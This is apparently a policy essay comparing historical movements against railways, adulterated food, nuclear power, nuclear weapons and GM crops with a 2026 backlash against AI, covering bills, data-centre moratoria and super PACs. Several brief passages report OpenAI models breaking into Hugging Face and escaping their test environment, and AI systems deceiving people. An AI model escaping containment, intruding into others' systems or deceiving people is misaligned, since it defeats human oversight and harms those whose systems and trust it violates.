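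Unlike most Luddites, Denise, the bookkeeper in Ohio, can vote and has a legal right to join a union. Their defeat is therefore a poor guide to what people like her could achieve.

### Farmers, railways and trusts

American farmers resented the railways for reasons that Denise would recognise. The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* explains that railways competed for long-distance freight but often had a monopoly on short routes. They also gave large shippers rebates that most farmers were too small to get.

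The Grange, a farmers' association founded in 1867, had nearly a million members at its peak in the mid-1870s. *The Midwest Farmers Movement That Challenged Gilded Age Capitalism* (Bourne, 2018) describes how it recruited them. Its founder, Oliver Kelley, mostly failed when he tried to set up branches by himself. He then began sending a paid recruiter to each area to win over a leading farmer by stressing the practical benefits of joining. That farmer helped sign up the neighbours. Members could buy and sell goods together, and one Minnesota branch kept a cheese committee until the First World War. These benefits gave people a reason to join even if they doubted that the Grange could defeat the railways.

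From 1869 to 1875, several Midwestern states passed laws to control what railways and grain warehouses could charge. City merchants and shippers campaigned for these laws as actively as farmers did, though farmers get most of the credit, according to the University of Groningen's *The Granger Laws*. Farmers in areas without a railway generally opposed the laws because they feared regulation would discourage companies from building one.

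The Supreme Court upheld this kind of state regulation in 1877 but sharply limited it in 1886, when it ruled that states couldn't regulate traffic that crossed their borders. That left most long-distance rates unregulated and led Congress to pass the Interstate Commerce Act the next year. Public anger had already brought many bills before Congress, and vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)* counts more than 150 in nearly twenty years, but none passed until after the ruling. By then even some railway managers supported a federal law, according to the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act*.

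In 1890 Congress passed the Sherman Act, which outlawed monopolistic combinations of companies. The Senate passed it 51–1 and the House 242–0, according to the National Archives' *Sherman Anti-Trust Act (1890)*. In the 1888 election, both parties had promised action against monopolies, as *Sherman Antitrust Act 26 Stat. 209 (1890)* records. But the law was easy to support partly because it was vague. It didn't define "trust" or "monopoly", and in 1895 the Supreme Court ruled that a company controlling about 98% of American sugar refining hadn't broken it. The government didn't use the law with much success until the early 1900s. The Interstate Commerce Act was also weak at first, with provisions that contradicted each other. Politicians who want to satisfy angry voters without doing much harm to the industry could pass similarly weak laws on AI.

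Farmers and their allies founded the Populist Party in 1891 and 1892, after both laws were passed, so the party had nothing to do with either. Its presidential candidate won 8.5% of the vote and four states in 1892, according to Teaching American History's *The Populist Party Platform and Expression of Sentiments*. The College of Charleston's *The Omaha Platform of the Populist Party, July 4, 1892* (2015) notes that the party faded rapidly after 1896.

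Many of the party's demands outlasted it. History Matters' *The Omaha Platform*, which reprints the party's programme, notes that Congress and the states later adopted a graduated income tax, the direct election of senators and the eight-hour day. They never adopted the party's plan for permanent public ownership of the railways. Bernie Sanders's plan for the public to own half of the largest AI companies is closer to the railway plan, while Elizabeth Warren's proposed taxes are closer to the income tax, which was adopted about twenty years after the platform.

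In their programme, the Populists also mixed resentment with warnings of catastrophe. They accused a few people of stealing the work of millions to build "colossal fortunes", and said that a conspiracy of financiers threatened "the destruction of civilization". Most Populist voters presumably cared more about their mortgages. But the accusation that a rich few are endangering everyone was familiar in American politics long before AI.

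### How a novel about workers became a law about meat

In 1904 a socialist newspaper gave Upton Sinclair $500 to write a novel about wage slavery. He set it in the meat-packing plants of Chicago, where workers had just lost a strike. A journalist who met him there remembered him announcing that he would write "the Uncle Tom's Cabin of the Labor Movement" (Wade, 1991, *The Problem with Classroom Use of Upton Sinclair's The Jungle*). *The Jungle* came out in February 1906 and quickly became a best-seller, but readers were shocked by a few pages about rats and filth in the meat. That October, Sinclair complained that he had aimed at the public's heart and "by accident" had "hit it in the stomach" (U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, *Upton Sinclair*).

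On 30 June 1906, about four months after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* appeared, President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Meat Inspection Act and the Food and Drugs Act. Neither law addressed the packing workers' wages or injuries, and Sinclair thought he had failed.

The reaction to *The Jungle* is the clearest historical support for the view that everyday harms outweigh resentment of the rich. Readers could have responded by supporting the strikers, but most were more worried about their own food. Similarly, Denise could tell a Senate committee how software took over half of her invoicing, and find that the senators mostly wanted to know whether it had leaked her customers' bank details.

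The food law followed more than 25 years of attempts in Congress and wasn't really the work of one novelist. Young, in *The Long Struggle for the Law*, traces it back to 1879, when a member of Congress introduced the first broad bill. Processors were selling "strawberry jam" made from apple scraps, glucose, coal-tar dye and timothy seeds, and people who had moved to cities could no longer judge their food by watching a neighbour grow it. Nearly 100 bills followed before 1906, according to the FDA's *The 1906 Food and Drugs Act and Its Enforcement*.

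Many of the early supporters were businesses. Honest manufacturers wanted protection from cheaper, adulterated products, and they disliked contradictory state laws. One jam maker complained about having to "manufacture differently for each state". Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, spent years bringing these firms together with doctors, farm chemists, women's clubs and sympathetic journalists. Whiskey blenders and makers of patent medicines still blocked the bill, mostly through quiet manoeuvres in Congress.

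Roosevelt asked for a law in December 1905, and the Senate had begun to act before the scandal. The scandal helped him overcome the leaders of the House. Meat sales fell by half, according to Young, and Germany and France banned American meat. Christopher Klein writes for History.com that Roosevelt published a summary of an official investigation and threatened to release the rest. The packers had lost foreign contracts, which gave them a commercial reason to accept inspection. They had used federal inspectors to reassure foreign buyers before, as Wade points out, and by 1900 the inspectors were working in 149 packing plants.

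Sinclair's book didn't have to be accurate to have this effect. Roosevelt said privately that three-quarters of what Sinclair said was false, and the first government investigators thought the plants in the novel bore little resemblance to the real ones. But the second investigation found enough filth for Roosevelt to use its findings, so people didn't have to rely on a socialist novelist's account. Campaigners who warn of extinction got similar help in July 2026, when OpenAI admitted that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, though the public had less personal reason to worry about the break-in than about the meat it had been eating.

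### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

The movement against nuclear power began in the late 1950s with efforts to protect scenery, according to *'We Are All Harrisburg'* (Del Pero, 2015). Conservationists objected to cooling towers in beautiful places, and residents stopped a reactor at Bodega Bay in California. Most Americans still expected nuclear power to bring progress and "power too cheap to meter". Electricity companies committed to buying 68 reactors between 1966 and 1968, compared with 22 in the previous eleven years.

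Del Pero gives several reasons why this confidence collapsed in the 1970s. More people cared about pollution, and many had lost faith in experts and politicians. Electricity companies promised more than their reactors could deliver. New environmental laws then let opponents go to court or intervene when a company applied for a permit. The government agency that was supposed to keep reactors safe also had the job of promoting them, so Congress created a separate regulator in 1974.

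Fear of radiation was only one reason for opposition to nuclear power. The historian Thomas Wellock, whom Del Pero quotes, thinks that "anti-elitism" and a wish for local control held diverse coalitions together, much as they did in fights over waste sites and housing. Conservatives and radicals could both object to distant experts deciding what to build in their town. Opponents of data centres have a similar range of motives and often use the same tactics.

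In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviewed more than forty polls from the following months. Before the accident, supporters of building more reactors outnumbered opponents by 26 percentage points. Shortly afterwards, the gap was one point. It widened to 19 points by August, narrowed again when a presidential commission reported on the accident, and stood at 12 points in January 1980. Supporters had regained about half of their lost lead in nine months.

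One reason may be that many people had changed their minds earlier. In October 1978, five months before the accident, a Harris poll found Americans opposed to a nuclear plant in their own community by 56% to 35%, a sharp reversal from previous years. That figure hardly changed after the accident. The accident also seemed to confirm what people already thought. Opponents said only luck had prevented a disaster, while supporters said the emergency systems had worked. People could argue about the Hugging Face break-in in the same way.

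The polls after Three Mile Island also look a lot like recent ones on AI. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary moratorium on new plants until the safety questions were answered, but no more than 20% wanted to close every plant permanently. Pollsters could shift opposition by 40 points by changing how much reassurance about safety the question included.

Forty percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often credit with ending reactor construction in the United States (Hultman and Koomey, 2013). The industry already had serious problems with costs and competition. Protesters made those problems worse, since a lawsuit that delays a half-built reactor for two years adds two years of interest payments. But companies might have cancelled many of the plants without the protests. The same caution applies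 to the data-centre projects that opponents have blocked or delayed, because a company short of money or electricity may blame local opposition instead.

Experts disagree about what caused lasting public opposition to nuclear power. The American Physical Society's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* says people were ambivalent after Three Mile Island and became firmly opposed after the much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986. But the researcher Eugene Rosa, in IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, found that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, alongside the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. If Rosa is right, fear of bombs may have spread to power stations. Fear of superintelligence could spread to ordinary AI products in the same way.

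In March 1999, 60% of Americans opposed building more nuclear reactors and 26% were in favour. Twenty years later, Gallup found the public split evenly, at 49% each, on using nuclear energy. In 2026, most people had no strong opinion, but among those who did, supporters outnumbered opponents by six to one, according to the polling firm Bisconti Research (2026). These polls asked different questions, but fear of nuclear power seems to have lasted for decades and then weakened.

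### The nuclear freeze

Walt, the retired pharmacist, would have fit in with the campaign to freeze nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the historian Lawrence Wittner describes how Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, persuaded American peace groups to unite behind it in 1979 and 1980. Many were already asking the United States to stop making nuclear weapons. Forsberg told them that most Americans would support that if the Soviet Union had to stop too. Campaigners for an AI treaty use the same argument when people ask about China.

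Forsberg had also thought of campaigning against military intervention abroad, but dropped the idea. Her plan for 1980 to 1984 had four stages:

1. Win over the peace organisations.
2. Get the backing of major interest groups.
3. Persuade middle America through a large programme of public education.
4. Bring the issue into elections.

The organisers put their headquarters in St Louis rather than on the East Coast, to keep the campaign close to ordinary Americans. Local enthusiasts put the freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980, without waiting for the last stage, and it won in 59 of 62 towns.

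The freeze campaign then grew faster than any AI movement has. On 12 June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people demonstrated in New York, according to the International Disarmament Institute. PauseAI's largest march by February 2026 had about 300 people. In autumn 1982, voters backed the freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum. Petitions gathered more than 2.3 million signatures. In 1983 polls, an average of 72% of Americans supported the freeze and 20% opposed it. The campaign had the support of the Catholic Church, most of the large Protestant churches, 25 national unions and more than 370 city councils.

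The nuclear freeze campaign didn't get a freeze. The House passed a freeze resolution in 1983. Wittner says the Senate defeated a similar one, while The Nation's *Remembering June 12* says weakened versions passed both chambers. Either way, President Reagan ignored the idea. The Democrats adopted the freeze for the 1984 election, and Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 of the 50 states. Most Americans agreed with the campaign but didn't base their votes on it, and the same is true of AI.

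Wittner thinks the campaign succeeded in other ways. Reagan had opposed every arms-control agreement his predecessors negotiated, and officials in his administration had talked about winning a nuclear war. In April 1982, shortly after two senators proposed a freeze, he began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983, during large protests in America and Europe, he told his startled secretary of state that he might propose abolishing nuclear weapons. In 1987 the two countries agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles, including the type the Dutch peace movement had protested against.

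It is hard to say how much of this the protesters caused. Reagan had no willing partner until Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, when the American movement was already shrinking. Wittner replies that Western peace campaigners influenced Gorbachev too, and Gorbachev said so himself. But Wittner wants the freeze to encourage today's campaigners, and Gorbachev also needed to cut military spending. The Nation reports that the share of Americans who wanted more military spending fell from 61% in 1981 to 16% in 1985. Some of those who changed their minds may just have thought the country was spending enough after four years of increases.

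Both accounts suggest that the movement faded because Reagan returned to negotiations and, in March 1983, proposed a missile defence that he said could make nuclear weapons obsolete. He now promised frightened people that he would remove the danger without a freeze. News coverage fell quickly after 1983. An AI company that announced a convincing solution to loss of control might weaken the campaign for a ban in the same way, even if the solution didn't work.

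People campaigning about extinction risk could still copy the referendums. A Massachusetts town had no power over Soviet missiles, but its residents' votes on them helped put the issue on the national agenda. A similar vote on superintelligence would let Walt act in his own town as well as write to Congress.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In 1996 a new variety of American GM soya beans began arriving in European ports, mixed with ordinary beans and without labels. Monsanto, an American chemical company, had designed the plants to survive its own weedkiller. That March, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow" disease. When officials said GM food was safe too, many people didn't believe them.

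People opposed genetically modified crops for different reasons. Some worried about allergies or effects on wildlife. Others disliked one company selling both the seed and the weedkiller, and using patents to stop farmers from saving seed for the next year. Monsanto and the farmers who bought its seed stood to gain, but shoppers took on any added risk for the same soya as before. Environmental groups, small farmers and shoppers could therefore campaign together without agreeing on which objection mattered most.

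Shoppers could also act easily, by asking supermarkets to stop using GM ingredients. In 1998 the British chain Iceland removed them from its own-brand products, and its competitors soon followed. In 1999 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, conceded that his company had probably antagonised more people than it persuaded. The European Union approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004. It also brought in strict rules on labelling and tracing ingredients. In 2015 it allowed national governments to ban the growing of GM crops even if European regulators considered them safe, and more than half did.

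No disaster ever confirmed the fears about health, and scientific bodies have repeatedly found that approved GM foods are as safe to eat as conventional ones. Yet the restrictions have lasted for decades. Fear alone is hard to accept as the explanation, and distrust of companies and officials probably helped to sustain the opposition. But the movement was less successful than the scarcity of GM food in European supermarkets suggests. European farmers still feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soya, because few shoppers ask what the animals were fed.

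People who dislike AI can't boycott it as easily. Someone can stop using ChatGPT, but can't easily tell whether an insurer used AI to assess a claim. Rules requiring companies to label such uses would make a boycott easier, so labelling may matter more to a backlash than it seems.

### Fear, resentment and new laws

These cases don't show that either fear or resentment generally lasts longer. Anger at monopolies lasted more than forty years, from the Grange to the lawsuits against Standard Oil, while the Luddite movement ended within six. Opposition to nuclear power lasted for decades, but the campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze had dwindled within ten years.

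The more durable movements all had somewhere to keep applying pressure. Farmers could go back to state legislatures, opponents of reactors could contest each new permit, and European shoppers could refuse GM food every week. The freeze campaign needed two governments to agree to one large decision, and had little left to do once the American president had refused. A campaign to ban superintelligence has the same weakness, but opponents of data centres can keep applying pressure because companies keep proposing new ones.

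Judged by votes in Congress, resentment has been more successful than fear at producing federal statutes. But the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 and the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 did little at first to the companies that had angered people. The food laws came from a more personal worry and had an effect sooner, through seizures, fines and prison terms for offenders. Fear of nuclear war produced treaties rather than statutes, and only when the other side also wanted them.

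In the railway and food cases, long campaigns had already given Congress many bills to choose from when a court ruling or a scandal created the need for a law. Some of the companies facing regulation had also decided that a national law would suit them. OpenAI similarly supported mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. Its support could make a law more likely to pass and more likely to be acceptable to OpenAI.

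Movements with mixed grievances were somewhat better than the others at changing company behavior. Food manufacturers changed their labels, American companies stopped ordering reactors, and European supermarkets dropped GM ingredients. The Luddites, who had the narrowest base, did worst, and the nuclear freeze movement held the largest march but didn't get its main demand. This supports the view that the two grievances about AI would be stronger together. However, the fears in the successful movements were about food or nearby reactors, which are much closer to everyday harms than to human extinction.

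### Limits of the comparison

Five cases can't establish a rule, especially when historians remember them because they were large. Many other movements against technology changed little. In the 1960s, fear that automation would cause mass unemployment led to a national commission in the United States, but no serious restrictions on machines. People who campaigned against mobile-phone masts combined fears about health with distrust of companies, and phone networks spread anyway. If 37 out of 40 movements with mixed grievances had failed, anyone who studied only the other three would conclude that mixing grievances works very well.

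The categories are also debatable. The food campaign could count as a movement about everyday harms rather than a mixed one, and the opposition to nuclear power as one driven mainly by fear. With so few cases, changing either label would weaken the conclusion about mixed grievances. Mixed movements may also do better just because they are bigger or because their members can use more tactics.

Campaigners on AI may have less time than their predecessors did. The railway law took nearly twenty years to win and the food law took 27. Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If he is right, a movement as slow as the food campaign would win its law far too late, in the 2050s. Otherwise, people who resent AI's owners may have decades to form unions and parties and bring lawsuits, as the farmers and their successors did.

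AI companies also differ from the companies that earlier movements opposed because they warn the public about their own product. No railway owner, meat packer or seed company told customers that its product might end humanity and then carried on making it. The closest precedent is the atomic bomb. In 1945 scientists who had worked on it founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to alert the public to the danger. Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the American bomb project, said on the radio in 1950 that hydrogen bombs could be designed to kill everyone on Earth. But these scientists had worked for a government at war, and they weren't selling bombs to the public.

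AI companies' warnings about their own technology could change how people react to an accident. The nuclear industry had insisted that its reactors were safe, so Three Mile Island made it look dishonest or incompetent. When OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment, the company could say that it had warned people about this kind of danger. Some will give it credit for honesty. Others will ask why it went ahead despite knowing the danger. Nobody could have asked Monsanto quite the same question, because it had not given such warnings about its own products.

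## How each grievance would change the coalition for regulation

The allies AI campaigners can recruit depend on what they demand, which in turn depends largely on their grievance. Harvey Wiley could recruit honest jam makers to the campaign for the 1906 food law because a national ban on fake jam would help their business. In AI, a tax on companies attracts different people from a ban on superintelligence. The table lists the people most likely to support and oppose each demand.

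| Demand | Grievance behind it | Likely supporters | Likely opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on AI wealth, public shares in AI companies | Elite resentment | Left-wing populists, some unions | Investors, free-market conservatives |
| Job protection | Elite resentment, everyday harms | Unions, office workers | Employers that use AI |
| Breaking up the largest companies | Elite resentment | Populists of left and right, smaller rivals | The largest AI companies |
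| Limits on data centres | Everyday harms, elite resentment | Neighbours, environmentalists | Developers, construction unions |
| Safety tests and licences | Extinction fear | Scientists, security officials, some AI companies' staff | Many start-ups and their investors |
| A pause or a treaty | Extinction fear | Groups such as PauseAI, some AI researchers | People who fear falling behind China |

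Individuals don't always fit these categories. Common Dreams reported that Jonathan Richard Schwarz, a scientist who left Google DeepMind, said he turned down other AI companies because of the power they were concentrating. His reason is closer to resentment than to fear of extinction. Unions are also on both sides, because some of their members build data centres and others may lose their jobs to the software that runs in them.

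### The Sanders-Casar bill

Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence when he and Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence. Its definition covers systems that do as well as people or better across a broad range of tasks, systems that could easily be modified to do so, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

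The Sanders-Casar bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get the department's approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. Bernie Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, compares this to the existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

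These terms address Walt's fear of extinction but do very little about Denise's anger. None of them would tax AI companies, give the public shares or protect anyone's job. But Sanders's office presented the bill as a way to "stop AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". Walt, who doesn't resent the rich, might support every clause of the bill but dislike how the press release describes it.

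Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. He said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't play such games, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Likely voters also supported the proposal by 68% to 25% in a poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress.

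President Trump was the most powerful obstacle. At the United Nations that month, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Casar said some in the technology industry objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

Not everyone who shares the fear behind the bill supported it, either. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He wasn't opposed to all limits on AI, since three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

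The bill's scope will probably cause difficulty. According to Roll Call, it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people or to help design biological weapons. Some AI systems have already deceived people, so the ban could apply to products now on sale, depending on how the department interpreted it. That would please some supporters of a pause but alarm anyone who backed the bill thinking it would ban only systems that don't exist yet.

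Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a weaker bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams contrasts with the Sanders-Casar plan. The bill would have a federal agency publish guidelines for using AI agents safely. It is easier to support because the guidelines would be voluntary.

### Sanders's plan for public shares

Three months earlier, Sanders had introduced a bill that Denise would like much more, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It includes his proposed one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*). The bill would also require companies with both AI and other businesses to separate them, which is a kind of antitrust action.

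Bernie Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that the shares would be worth $7 trillion and that paying out 5% a year would give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of about 340 million Americans. Policy analysts quoted by The Center Square, one of whom called the idea "nutty", said the tax would drive AI companies abroad.

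Sanders's two bills would be awkward to pass together. If a ban on superintelligence halved the value of AI companies, Denise's cheque would fall from about $1,000 to about $500, giving her a reason to oppose the ban.

Sanders can answer that the shares come with votes, which the public could use to slow AI down. A seven-person commission would cast those votes and could in principle stop a company from training a dangerous system. The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress. That might worry Walt, because a president who believes that America must win the race to superintelligence could look for people on the list who agree.

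### New York's data-centre moratorium

In New York, environmental groups and local residents won a pause on large data centres, which are much easier to define than superintelligence. On 4 June 2026 the state legislature passed a bill to stop issuing permits for them for a year, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill covered data centres that could draw more than 20 megawatts. It also required public hearings, an environmental study, and separate electricity and water rates for data centres.

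Supporters of the data centre moratorium sent more than 60 memos backing it, according to New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Gonzalez, who sponsored the bill in the Senate, worked with environmental justice organisations and Food & Water Watch, a national campaign group. The bill also required builders to pay workers the local going rate and use American iron or steel, which looks like an attempt to win over unions.

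Not every union was won over. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* quoted Mark McManus, president of a union for plumbers and pipefitters, as saying that a moratorium "kills good-paying union jobs". A wage rule doesn't help pipefitters if nobody is building anything. Denise might look to unions for protection from AI, but a union whose members build data centres has good reason to oppose her.

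Governor Kathy Hochul, who was running for re-election, had said that towns should decide for themselves, but on 14 July she signed an executive order pausing state environmental permits for up to a year. The order applied only to data centres using 50 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Linklaters. An organiser at the New York Public Interest Research Group, a non-profit, called it a compromise between the technology industry and her constituents.

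The moratorium mostly addresses everyday harms. Hochul's reasons included electricity, noise, land and water, and a company could meet those objections without giving up any wealth or making its AI safer. The pause also does little for Walt, because companies can build elsewhere. At the end of 2025, New York and New Jersey together had 657 megawatts of operating data centres, while Virginia had 11,275.

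A national moratorium would be more useful to him. In March 2026 Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, proposed halting AI data centre construction nationwide until Congress passed a safety law. The bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without similar protections. The text published by Sanders's Senate office cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio's call to prohibit superintelligence, which gives people who fear extinction a reason to join data centres' neighbours who are worried about water.

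William Lawrence, who won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan in August, campaigned on both grievances. He first appealed to local fears about data centres, and after Jacob Coxon resigned, he called for a pause on building both data centres and AI models.

Such an alliance could break up once companies meet some members' demands. If developers supplied their own clean electricity and recycled their water, environmentalists might stop objecting, even if the developers were using their data centers to train the system Walt feared most.

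### New York's RAISE Act

New York also has a law about catastrophic risk, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which covers the most advanced AI systems, known as frontier models. State senator Andrew Gounardes and assembly member Alex Bores wrote it. Technology lobbyists and venture capitalists spent millions trying to block or weaken it, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). The sponsors cited warnings from the International AI Safety Report, whose expert advisers came from 30 countries.

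Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers rewrite it. She had proposed replacing it with a near copy of a weaker Californian law, but legislators negotiated some of their terms back in, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The table uses the comparison in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

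| | Original act | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Every year | No requirement |
| Models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developers may not release them | No ban, but developers must publish how they handle catastrophic risks |
| Serious safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours, or 24 if someone faces imminent death or serious injury |
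| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Staff who report dangers | Specific protection from retaliation | No specific protection |
| Companies covered | Those spending heavily on computing | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |

Under the final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, the state will learn more about what AI companies are doing but will gain little power to stop them. A first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue, even for the smallest company the law covers.

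Walt would still support the law, because it deals with AI systems that evade human control or help people make weapons. But according to Cooley, a single incident counts as a catastrophe if it kills or badly injures over 50 people or costs over $1 billion, so the law also covers disasters far smaller than extinction.

The sponsors nevertheless promoted the law partly by appealing to resentment. Gounardes accused "Big tech oligarchs" of putting profits ahead of safety, and Bores said that a handful of "AI giants" shouldn't be in charge of the future. The amended version addresses these complaints a little by requiring large developers to disclose some of their owners to the state and pay towards the cost of regulating them.

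Hochul weakened New York's data-centre bill despite its popular support, just as she weakened the RAISE Act. But voters' anger may have pushed her to act on data centres, which she had wanted to leave to towns. The RAISE Act's supporters had persuaded the legislature, but then had to defend an audit requirement that few voters had heard of.

### Demands that serve both

Campaigners can test whether a demand serves both grievances by asking whether each group would still want it if the other's worry disappeared. Suppose scientists proved that AI could never cause extinction. Denise would still have reason to want independent safety standards, because she doesn't trust companies to report honestly on themselves. If a charity owned every AI company, Walt would still want someone outside to test the companies' systems.

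Compulsory incident reports also pass this test, as does protection for employees who report danger, because those employees may reveal either a reckless experiment or a plan to mislead the public. Liability for harm passes too, since it would make owners pay and give them a reason to be careful. A public share in profits fails because the money would not make Walt any safer. A ban limited to superintelligence also fails because it would not cover Denise's invoicing software.

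Demands that the whole coalition shares may be nobody's top priority. Most Americans want independent safety standards, but New York's audit requirement was dropped without a public outcry on the scale of the data-centre protests. A coalition could put audits in the same bill as something people will campaign for, such as child safety or limits on data centres.

### Whether to build a popular movement

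In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht argued that safety campaigners should not try to build a broad public movement. He thinks technical arguments about loss of control would attract too few people, so organisers would have to use worries about jobs, inequality and the environment, and these more popular causes would gradually take over the movement.

He thinks even a disciplined movement would struggle because useful safety policies change with the technology. Campaigners who had built a movement around limiting the computing power companies could use to train GPT-4-level systems would now be defending an unworkable rule. Members tend to see a change of demands as betrayal. Road safety campaigners can justify moving from seat belts to speed limits by pointing to the number of deaths, but nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction has gone down.

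Leicht also thinks a movement could squander safety campaigners' advantages. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal block on state AI laws, partly because populists such as Steve Bannon had convinced them that ordinary people opposed the block. Leicht doubts the populists would have succeeded if the block's supporters could have traced the opposition to paid organisers.

He worries about experts' reputations too. A movement's extreme members can help or harm its moderates, which is called the radical flank effect. They can help as long as the public can tell the two groups apart, which is difficult when the same donors fund both.

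Leicht would rather have separate groups with narrow concerns. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned for laws against sexual images of children. Unions could campaign on jobs in the same way, and artists on copyright. A mistake by one group would then do less damage to the others.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues the opposite ("normies" is internet slang for ordinary people). It describes a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 that attracted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will act on AI one way or another and that organised groups will shape what it does. He expects lawmakers to ignore people who fear extinction if those people stay away.

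McCoy thinks campaigners should start with jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these "symptoms" of a deeper problem, a small group of unaccountable billionaires seeking enormous power, and thinks that stopping them would also deal with the danger of extinction. That last claim is the weakest part of his argument, because an elected government or a cooperative could also build a system that it couldn't control, with the same danger of extinction.

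Leicht told Transformer that he has no solution to the "huge epistemic gap" between AI insiders and everyone else. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a programme for video creators, complained that people in AI safety rarely act without proof that something will work. But Transformer's side also lacks evidence, since nobody has yet shown that a broad coalition would keep extinction on its list of demands.

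Both sides could use Sanders as evidence. He took up the danger of extinction while still attacking oligarchs, which is what Transformer would hope for and the reverse of the takeover Leicht feared. But he had also met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at their offices in February, and persuading a powerful politician in private is the sort of work Leicht wants to protect.

Leicht wrote that safety campaigners had no goal as ambitious as Brexit, a simple demand that united people with very different motives. By September 2026 they had such a goal, a ban on superintelligence. This demand doesn't depend on a particular amount of computing power, so it may last longer than the ones he criticised, but it still leaves the hard technical decisions to whoever writes the rules.

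The strongest reply to Leicht is that safety campaigners don't control whether a movement exists. *Artificial Debates* argues that an ambitious politician will probably notice the hostility to AI and organise it around a ban. Hundreds of local groups already oppose data centres. Leicht's advice about narrow groups therefore seems more useful than his advice against a movement. Campaigners can work with parents or unions on particular laws without pretending that everyone joined out of fear of extinction.

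### The super PACs and the midterms

AI companies and their critics fought over regulation through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network, received much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. Public First, which Anthropic has helped fund, supports AI safety rules.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. They spent $21.3 million of it supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who lost the Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat in June. The spending may have hurt him, but he told The Intercept that it also "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

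The industry's groups then became more cautious. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, while its network reported having $34 million in cash. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

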